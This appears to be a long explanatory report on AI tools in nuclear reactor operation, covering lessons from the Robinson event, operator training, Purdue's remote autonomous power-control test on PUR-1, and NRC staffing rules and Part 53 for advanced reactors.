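| A cooling valve that closes when its power dips | In 2008, from data recorded during a test | An engineer with more than a year to check | Yes, by fixing the simulator and training the crews, or changing the valve's controls |
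| The excessive cooldown | Within minutes of the trip | The supervisor and one operator, with at most eight minutes before safety injection | Perhaps not, because they thought the cooldown was normal |
| The closed cooling valve | Within a minute or two | The same two people | Probably, since they could reopen it from the control room |
| The failure to switch tanks | At about 19:00 | The same two people | Yes, but they had already missed an alarm on the tank |
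| The transformer fault that made the reset dangerous | At any time before 22:34 | The shift manager or engineers at the plant, with over three hours | Yes, though an alarm was already showing it |

The breaker probably offered the best opportunity. A fuse in its trip circuit had failed, so the breaker couldn't open and its lamp was dark. Staff replaced the bulb twice, assumed the socket was faulty and gave the repair low priority. Later work requests were cancelled in favour of the first one. Unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, this one correctly indicated a problem. The reactor would have tripped that night anyway, but a working breaker would have cut off the cable before the fault damaged a transformer, and the crew would probably have faced a much simpler event.

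Software that sorts work requests could have flagged the breaker, but it could also have learned from past decisions that dark lamps are minor. The station's engineers already knew about the lamp and didn't see what it implied. A simple rule to check the breaker's control power whenever a new bulb doesn't light might have done better, and it wouldn't require AI. If a plant found 100 dark lamps a year, each check took an hour, and only one of the lamps indicated a breaker that couldn't open, the checks would still be worth the 100 hours.

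The 2008 test data are a better argument for an analytic tool. During that test, the cooling valve closed at about the moment the diesel generator restored power, just as it did in 2010. Somebody reopened it about two hours later, and either nobody recognised the behaviour as odd or nobody pursued it. Software that compared every valve's movements with the expected response could have flagged this one, and an engineer would have had plenty of time to investigate. But the software would need an accurate expected response. One of the plant's documents listed the wrong power source for the valve's control circuit, so a model built from it might also have been wrong.

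The closed valve is the strongest case for a tool in the control room. The first alarm for a hot pump bearing came at 19:24, so a message at 18:53 would have warned the crew about half an hour earlier. That message might have been hard to produce, however, because several power supplies had failed and many readings would have looked abnormal at once. An anomaly detector could have flagged dozens of them, and the tool would have needed to rank seal cooling among the most urgent.

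An AI alarm filter could have made the tank problem worse. The tank's level normally falls after safety injection, so a filter that hides expected alarms might have hidden the low-level alarm. The level was expected to fall only until the pumps switched to the other tank, so a useful filter would have had to detect that the switch had not happened. The existing alarm procedure gave the steps for making the switch by hand, but nobody opened it.

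The second fire is different because the crew had time. They started a procedure for stabilising the plant after a normal trip, although the plant was damaged and an alarm still showed the transformer fault. An assistant that compared each planned step with the active alarms might have stopped them. A call to the outage command centre might also have stopped them. Technical staff there were available to assess the damage, but the shift manager didn't ask them to.

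On this evidence, better preparation would have helped more than better analysis during the Robinson event, because most of the information was already on the panels. Analysis could have helped more in the preceding months, when engineers had time to use it. At Three Mile Island, the crew needed both better preparation and better analysis, because one crucial instrument was misleading and their training led them to misread another.

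### How crews train now

US plants train operators using what the NRC calls a systems approach. Trainers analyse the tasks that operators perform, write learning objectives for them, teach and test those objectives, and revise the course when operators' work reveals a gap. Robinson's training violation concerned a lesson that failed to explain the reason for a step involving pump seal cooling. An operator who knows a step but not its purpose can't adapt it when the plant doesn't behave as the procedure describes.

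Operators continue training after they get a licence, in requalification cycles of up to two years. Each cycle includes a written examination, simulator scenarios for the crew, and job performance measures, which test one person on one task. Even a good examination covers only what its writers think to include. In one older inspection, NRC staff found that the simulator scenarios were effective at identifying areas for retraining, but that some written questions were flawed.

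In a 2011 NRC examination task for a Robinson reactor operator, the reactor is at 50% power and the previous shift started checking for coolant leaks an hour ago. The operator receives the readings, including temperatures and tank levels, and has to complete the evaluation, which should take about 15 minutes. The calculation is essentially a water balance, which is also the basis of some of PRO-AID's equations. An operator who keeps practicing it could check a tool's leak diagnosis by hand.

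A simulator that doesn't respond as the plant would can teach operators the wrong responses, even while it is being used to test them. In 2015 the NRC issued a White finding to the River Bend plant in Louisiana because of errors in how its simulator responded. The agency concluded that the errors had led to "negative training", meaning that operators learned something false about their plant. This contributed to their difficulty in controlling the plant after a reactor trip on 25 December 2014.

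Crews also practise three-part communication, in which the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition was correct. This catches misheard numbers and mixed-up equipment names, but it can't establish that the original message was true. At Three Mile Island, an operator could have reported that the relief valve was closed and confirmed a correct repetition, even though the valve was open.

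In peer checking, a second person verifies an action before the first person carries it out. It works best when the checker looks for independent evidence. The NRC has published an account of a trainee who failed to close a diesel generator's breaker. The qualified operator and the peer checker believed that the trainee hadn't turned the switch far enough or held it long enough, so they agreed on a second attempt, which also failed. The checker had shared the belief without testing it, and a crew could do the same with a plausible message from an AI.

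### Fitting a tool into the crew

A plant that adds a diagnostic tool to its control room would first need to decide who reads the messages. At Robinson, the technical advisor, who seems the natural choice, was busy classifying the emergency when the crew most needed help. Sending the messages to everyone would be worse, because each person could assume that someone else was dealing with them, and Robinson's crew already had too many interruptions. One person should be responsible for the messages. Minimum staffing rules can ensure that enough people are present but not that this person is free, so the plant should protect that person from other duties or name a substitute.

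The owner also needs a set procedure for handling each message. He or she could read it aloud, name the instrument that would confirm or contradict it, and ask another operator to check that instrument. The supervisor would then decide. This would add perhaps 30 seconds to each message, so the plant would have to limit the tool to messages worth that much attention in an emergency.

Trainers would then have to make the tool fail in the simulator. Operators who train with a tool that is always right learn to accept its advice, which is how automation bias develops. The crew should sometimes receive a wrong diagnosis, no diagnosis when there is a fault, or a screen frozen on old data, without knowing beforehand which it will be. The simulated tool also has to match the real one, including its delays and its behaviour when sensors lose power. Otherwise operators could learn to expect the wrong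 behaviour from the simulator, as happened with the valve at Robinson.

Crews would also need regular practice without the tool, so they don't lose the skill of diagnosing faults themselves. The leak calculation would be a good exercise to keep.

All this takes simulator time. Suppose, for example, that each crew has 60 hours of it a year, and trainers want the crew to face ten important faults, each with the tool right, wrong, silent and switched off. At 90 minutes each, including the discussion afterwards, those 40 scenarios would fill all 60 hours. Running eight a year would take 12 hours, a fifth of the total, but the crew would need five years to finish, and the developer would probably have changed the tool by then.

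Those 12 hours would have to come out of other training. Robinson's crews needed more practice with complicated events, so replacing that practice with training on a tool would be unwise. Trainers could combine the two by simulating a fire, a partial loss of power and a misleading diagnosis from the tool in one session. But they would still have to prepare the scenario, keep the simulated tool up to date and work out afterwards whether the crew had misunderstood the plant or the software. A plant that can't spare this time should probably have its engineers use the tool instead of its operators.

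### AI in the simulator

AI may enter operator training before it enters the control room. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, dated 6 October 2026, reports that Nuclearn will work with GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear plant simulators. GSE plans to let instructors write scenarios in ordinary language. Its simulators would also produce session summaries, quizzes adapted to each trainee, and explanations of the plant's physics. The companies have only announced these plans, and the article gives no test results.

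The scenario tool could address one of the weaknesses at Robinson, because instructors might run more complicated events if they could assemble one in an hour instead of a week (again, made-up numbers). But someone would have to check that the simulator responded realistically, which gets harder as scenarios combine more failures. Robinson's simulator would have unrealistically handled a loss of power smoothly and kept the cooling valve open, whether an instructor or the tool wrote the scenario.

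Automatic summaries could help trainers notice that several crews were making the same mistake. But Robinson's trainers had written down many of the problems without software, and their comments hadn't improved performance enough. A summary is useful only if somebody changes the training because of it. Automatic explanations of plant physics carry more risk, because a trainee may remember a fluent but false explanation for years. Instructors would need to verify each explanation before trainees saw it.

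Nuclearn also plans to use simulator access and data in its own products, including decision support for operators. Its co-founder Jerrold Vincent calls simulators "one of the richest sources of grounded, plant-specific data" for an AI. A simulator can indeed produce thousands of examples of faults that real plants almost never have, but those examples are only as accurate as the simulator. An AI trained on Robinson's simulator before 2010 would have learned that the cooling valve stays open when power dips, and it would have passed a test on the same simulator. Developers should therefore also test such a tool on records of real events, especially events where a plant and its simulator behaved differently.

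### Who gains most from the help

Less prepared crews need a diagnostic tool more than strong crews, which may have little need for one, but they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. This suggests that plants should improve their crews before they buy tools, but simple arithmetic complicates the argument.

Suppose a strong crew working alone finds the cause of a fault 90% of the time and a weaker crew 50%. The tool is right 95% of the time. Both crews accept its correct answers, but the strong crew catches and corrects 80% of its errors and the weaker crew only 20%. With the tool, the strong crew finds the cause 99% of the time and the weaker crew 96%. The weaker crew gains 46 percentage points and the strong crew 9, even though the weaker crew is worse at spotting the tool's errors.

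The result depends on somebody in the crew being free to read the tool's messages and use them. If the weaker crew is so busy that it misses half of them, its success rate with the tool is only 73%. Robinson's crew missed or didn't act on several alarms that were already available, so a busy crew might well miss a new tool's messages too. The tool may also be much less accurate in rare events than its 95% average. If it is right only 40% of the time in those events, the strong crew's success rate is 88%, slightly lower than without the tool, and the weaker crew's is 52%, barely higher than without it.

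Supporters of AI also argue that when a plant's most experienced people retire, it may lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, and that a tool could preserve some of it. At least one utility has asked whether PRO-AID might let it avoid replacing an employee. But experience alone wasn't enough at Robinson, where operators, maintenance staff and engineers all failed to fully understand what an unlit breaker lamp could mean.

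In April 2010, the NRC issued a notice to the industry recording the lesson from that failure. A document assistant could retrieve the notice whenever someone reports an unlit lamp on a breaker, including at a plant where nobody remembers Robinson. This would be a modest use of AI, well outside the control loop, and an electrician could check the answer by testing a fuse.

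## Automatic power control at Purdue and the rules on staffing

Fuel forecasts, document searches, anomaly flags and diagnoses affect a plant only if a person acts on them. At Purdue University in Indiana, researchers removed that step for one small task by letting software in another state adjust the power of a running research reactor, Purdue University Reactor Number One (PUR-1). *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) announced the test, and *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) covered it ten weeks later, in September.

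The test linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. Software calculated how an auxiliary rod should move and sent commands to Purdue, where a motor moved the rod. The team smoothed out small fluctuations to hold the power steady, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand.

### An extra rod beside the reactor's own

The software could not move PUR-1's three control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the reactor, whose digital control system sends out readings through a one-way link, and a separate test rig in the reactor pool, whose own controller can receive commands. The commands come from a digital twin, a computer model of the reactor updated with live readings. The rig moves a rod containing indium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, so each movement slightly raises or lowers the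 reactor's power.

The one-way link gives less protection here than it would with software that only monitors the reactor. It keeps the twin from sending anything to the reactor's control system, but the twin can still change the reactor's power through the rig, because the extra rod acts on the same neutrons as the reactor's own rods. Safety therefore depends heavily on how little the extra rod can change the power.

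A weak rod is fairly safe because of how fission releases neutrons. Most neutrons appear at the instant a nucleus splits, but in PUR-1 about 0.75% appear after delays of a fraction of a second to about a minute. As long as the surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next stays well below that share, the power can't rise faster than the delayed neutrons allow, and a controller that acts once a second can keep up. If the surplus exceeded that share, neutrons would multiply without the delayed ones, in generations lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and no motor could respond in time.

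If the software had malfunctioned, the reactor's protection system could still have shut it down. Idaho National Laboratory quotes one of its directors as saying that the reactor's safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". An operator at the console could also have moved the real rods to counteract the extra one, as operators did while Theos and colleagues were measuring the extra rod's effect.

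### Did it use AI?

The test had two stages. In the first, the team used what Idaho National Laboratory calls a digital control loop. The laboratory doesn't name the algorithm, but Theos and colleagues list three that can drive the same rod. The simplest is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard industrial method that adds three terms:

Correction = *K*₁ × (present error) + *K*₂ × (error added up over time) + *K*₃ × (rate of change of the error)

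If the target is 6.0 kilowatts and the reading is 5.9, the first term moves the rod in proportion to the 0.1-kilowatt difference. If the power stays at 5.9, the second term grows and moves the rod further. The third term slows the movement as the power approaches its target. Engineers choose the three constants, and the formula doesn't learn, so most people wouldn't call it AI.

Another option is model predictive control, in which software uses a model of the reactor to compare possible rod movements over the next few seconds. It picks the best one that stays within limits on power, reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or shrink) and how fast power changes. It carries out the first part of that movement, takes a new reading and repeats the calculation. This isn't learned control either, if the model comes from physics.

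The third option, reinforcement learning, is a form of AI in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score for each result and adjusts itself to score higher. The team added it in the second stage of the test, with a model "running in software that simulates how physical forces interact within the reactor". This probably means that the model used the simulation to work out its commands and then moved the real rod, but the wording leaves some doubt about how much of the live adjustment the model did.

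The laboratory's announcement also does not report how large the fluctuations were, how long the test lasted, or whether the learned controller held the power steadier than the ordinary loop had. The test is good evidence that commands can travel between three states and move a rod in time, but hardly any that learning improves control.

### Old automation and learned automation

Commercial plants automated much of their power control long ago. In a pressurised water reactor, the temperature of the coolant entering the core should follow a programme that depends on turbine power. According to *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026), plants keep the reactor and turbine in balance either by moving groups of control rods or by changing the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the coolant. Many plants have a conventional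 controller that moves the rods when the temperature departs from its programme. The paper also mentions a newer advisory product, OAPS, which uses calculations similar to an automatic controller's to find good strategies for changing power and recommends them to control room operators in real time.

Researchers have studied learned control of reactors since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Several recent studies found that reinforcement learning followed a changing power target better than a PID controller with fixed constants. Such a controller is a rather weak baseline, because a reactor responds differently at 30% power than at full power, and one set of constants can't suit both. A fairer comparison would use a PID controller whose constants change with power, or model predictive control.

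The same paper criticises how researchers test learned controllers. Most studies train a controller for a single plant and report its error on a single power change, which doesn't show how often it would fail over thousands of different power changes. The paper reports thousands of runs, but they were done on simulators.

Engineers can calculate in advance how much delay a PID loop will tolerate before the power starts to swing. With a large neural network they usually have to run it and see, and they can't run every case. One remedy is to put fixed rules around the learned parts. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes such a design in slides on a related project:

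1. A machine-learning model identifies the reactor's state, such as startup or constant power.
2. Fixed rules limit which control actions the system may consider.
3. A neural network forecasts what each remaining action would do.
4. A scoring system rejects any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint and selects the best of the others.

The rules in the second step work even if the neural network is wrong, but the check in the fourth step depends on the forecast's accuracy. Theos and colleagues followed PUR-1 through two cycles of startup, operation at up to 65% power and shutdown, and found that their twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. If a forecast of 9.5 kilowatts were too low by that much, the real power would be about 10.4 kilowatts, above the reactor's limit of 10.

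Theos and colleagues acknowledge that the twin's models, like the other learned tools, become unreliable outside their training conditions. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the extra rod's position also picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false readings, until the team moved it and averaged its output. An automatic controller would have acted on a false jump in the rod's position that a person might have ignored.

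Remote control adds delay. The twin has to finish each cycle within a second, and encrypting and sending the data took about 0.39 seconds in separate tests at Purdue. If messages stop arriving, the twin can estimate the reactor's power from a physics model until they resume. The estimate will be good if nothing unusual happens in the meantime, but the model can't predict that a rod will stick.

### Ten microwaves

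PUR-1's licence allows 10 kilowatts of heat, according to *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power that about ten microwave ovens use. A large commercial reactor produces around 300,000 times as much. The decay heat figures here are rough textbook values that assume long operation at full power, so they overstate PUR-1's:

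| | PUR-1 | Large commercial reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Heat at full power | 10 kW | About 3,000 MW |
| Decay heat just after shutdown | 0.6 kW | 180 MW |
| Decay heat an hour later | 0.1 kW | 30 MW |
| Normal cooling | Natural circulation in a pool | Pumped water that makes steam |

Thirty megawatts of heat can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. The corresponding heat from PUR-1 is about what an incandescent light bulb gives off, and the pool absorbs it without anyone having to act. In one five-hour experiment with the reactor running, the water near the pool's surface warmed by about 1 °C.

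WPTV's *Saint Lucie Nuclear Power Plant Unit 1 manually shut down* (2026) reports that three control rods dropped into the core of a Florida reactor running at full power on 13 August. Operators tripped the reactor by hand and then removed the decay heat by sending steam to the condenser, a step that had no equivalent in the Purdue test.

The control problem is also simpler at Purdue. In a commercial reactor, a change in power changes the temperature of the fuel and water, which changes the power again. Over several hours, the amount of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, also changes and can shift power from one part of the core to another. Both effects are tiny at 10 kilowatts, so a controller that holds PUR-1 steady hasn't had to deal with them. The announcement doesn't mention any test with a failed sensor, a stuck rod or a large power change.

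### Who may move the controls

For existing plants, the main US rules on who operates a reactor are in section 50.54 of the federal nuclear regulations, paragraphs (i) to (m):

- **(i)** Only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the controls, apart from narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees.
- **(j)** People may use other equipment that could affect reactivity or power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.
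- **(k)** A licensed operator or senior operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating.
- **(l)** The people who direct licensed operators must hold senior licences.
- **(m)** A senior operator must be on site or on call during operation, and on site for startups and some other events. Power reactors need more people. A plant with one operating unit needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift, with a senior operator in the control room at all times.

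The federal regulations in the eCFR define controls as mechanisms whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Purdue's extra rod seems to fit that definition, in which case paragraph (i) would apply. If the rod counts as an experiment instead, paragraph (j) would require an operator's consent. Idaho National Laboratory says the system meets the NRC's requirements because it works alongside the reactor's safety controls and doesn't replace them. That explanation addresses reactor protection but not who was manipulating the rod.

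The announcement doesn't name the person at the console either. Paragraph (k) applies to research reactors too, so somebody with a licence should have been there even though nobody moved a rod by hand. Purdue had suitable staff, since Chatzidakis lists himself and the reactor supervisor, True Miller, as senior operators and a third staff member as an operator.

### A display, a recommendation and an automatic action

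The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes four levels of autonomy. At the first, the machine gives people insight, and at the second, it makes recommendations that people check and carry out. At the third, the machine decides and acts under human supervision, and at the fourth, it decides and acts without human intervention. Three hypothetical tools for changing a commercial reactor's power show how these levels relate to section 50.54.

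A display that predicts the reactor's power over the next hour is at the first level. It doesn't operate any controls, so the rules on manipulating controls don't restrict it. Operators might still rely on it too much, but the staffing rules don't cover that risk.

The second tool recommends inserting a group of rods by three steps. A licensed operator moves the rods, so the plant complies with paragraph (i) whether or not the operator checked the advice. If the tool instead recommends a change to the feedwater system, a worker elsewhere in the plant might carry it out. Colder feedwater can raise reactor power, so paragraph (j) requires the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls. An operator who doesn't understand why the tool recommends the change arguably has only part of the knowledge needed.

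The third tool moves the rods itself. Paragraph (i) is about people, and plants have used conventional automatic rod control for decades with a licensed operator who selects automatic mode, watches it and can switch it off. The wording doesn't obviously forbid a learned controller that works the same way. The owner would find it harder to justify the change to the plant's safety analysis, because there is no method for calculating how often an AI component fails. Section 50.54 requires the same crew however good the controller is, so automation alone can't save a plant those salaries.

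### What Part 53 changes

New reactors can also be licensed under Part 53, a set of rules that the NRC's commissioners voted to finalise on 26 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The rules took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Developers can still use the older framework, and nothing changes for existing plants.

Under the new framework, staffing depends more on the design. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that a developer can propose its own number of licensed operators and support it with analysis, whereas the older rules would require an exemption.

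Part 53 also creates a category called self-reliant-mitigation facilities. Perkins Coie, a law firm, describes these as plants that meet the safety criteria without counting on any human action to limit an accident. Their staff don't need individual NRC licences. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job at such a plant may involve manipulating the controls automatically holds a general licence, provided they observe its restrictions and follow the plant's procedures. Plants that depend on people to limit accidents still have operators and senior operators.

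The clearest change for automation is in load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to match demand. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) says the provisions allowing it are new and exclusive to Part 53. According to the eCFR, an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with more cautious settings than usual must be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could threaten safe operation. One of the three is enough, so a plant could change power all day without a person approving each change.

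A developer who wants software to both receive and refuse demands no longer has to argue that the staffing rules allow it. This isn't approval of learned control. The rule doesn't distinguish between a PID controller and a neural network, and the developer would still have to show that the plant was safe with either one.

### The NRC's review of its rules for AI

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its existing rules were adequate for AI. The review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. The report, published in October 2024, found the framework "generally sufficient" but identified areas where more guidance might help, including manual actions, testing, and training and human factors.

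All three matter for automatic control. A guide written for a person closing a valve has no criteria for software that closes it. A test programme that checks equipment before startup and at fixed intervals may not suit a model that developers retrain between tests. Training guidance covers how to prepare operators to run the equipment, but a supervisor of a learned controller mostly needs practice at recognising when the controller is wrong. "Generally sufficient" therefore means only that the NRC can probably review an AI application under its present rules. It does not establish what evidence would be enough to approve one.

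Little of the NRC's work since then has dealt with AI that acts on a reactor. The agency had published principles with the Canadian and British regulators a month before the review came out. It is now working with France and Germany on software that analyses the text of event reports, "while keeping expert judgment firmly in the loop". It also holds annual workshops and funds research, including on using machine learning to plan inspections. As of November 2026, its public summary of this work included no new rule or guide for learned control.

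The NRC now uses "super intelligence", or SI, on its pages instead of AI, although some older titles still use AI. Elsewhere the term usually means a machine far more capable than any person, but the NRC applies it to tools as ordinary as a program that sorts event reports. The new wording therefore doesn't mean that the agency expects machines to surpass human reactor operators.

### Fewer people at small reactors

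The main argument for smaller crews is cost. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people, so four licensed positions take about 20. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, they cost $4 million a year. For a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity 90% of the time, that is about 50 cents per megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt microreactor, it is about $100, which would probably make the business unprofitable. If one crew could run ten microreactors from a single control room, the cost would fall to about $10.

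Chatzidakis makes this argument for fleets of small reactors in remote places, and says PUR-1 could help quantify the savings. *Working to automate nuclear plant operations* (Apte, 2026) profiles a former naval officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on remote and autonomous operation for the same reason.

Supporters can also argue that people have less to do at such plants. A small reactor produces less decay heat, and some designs can lose it to their surroundings without pumps, valves or operators. Operators can also do harm, as they did at Three Mile Island when they cut back emergency cooling that was working.

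Speed is another argument for automatic control of some reactors. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding a test of autonomous control on a small fast reactor, which uses neutrons without slowing them down. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test* quotes the agency as calling the rapid changes in these reactors "too complex for human operators to manage independently". DARPA has space and undersea power in mind, which is close to the exception Bye allows for reactors on satellites or the moon. The argument is much weaker for a microreactor that runs at steady power beside a mine.

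### Keeping people in charge

An analysis that finds no need for human action covers only the events its writers included. Robinson's safety analysis presumably didn't include a crew resetting relays while a fault remained unrepaired, or a lamp that staff misread for 17 months. Fewer such surprises are possible in a simpler reactor, but its first owners will have less experience of how it fails.

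The dropped rods at Saint Lucie suggest another reason. When rods fall into a core, power drops. A controller designed only to restore power would pull other rods out, which could overheat fuel far from the fallen rods. Designers can block this response with a simple interlock, but only for faults they have thought of. A person who sees three rods fall can conclude that something is badly wrong and shut the reactor down without knowing the cause.

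One operator can probably oversee ten reactors if they develop problems on different days, but a storm, a network failure or a faulty software update could affect all ten at once. The operator would then have to take over after months of watching automation work, with skills that may have faded. The savings from sharing a crew between reactors depend on assuming that this won't happen, or that the reactors will stay safe without intervention when it does.

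The case for a small remote crew therefore depends largely on whether a reactor's design makes the worst possible command harmless. Purdue did this by giving the software control of a weak rod in a reactor with almost no decay heat. The developer of a microreactor would have to show that the reactor would shut down and cool itself without human help even if the controller moved every rod it has access to as far and as fast as the motors allow. If a design passes that test, a mistake by the AI would mostly just reduce electricity output, and the case for a small remote crew is strong. Large existing plants can't pass, because for days after a shutdown they need working equipment to remove decay heat and people to notice when that equipment fails.
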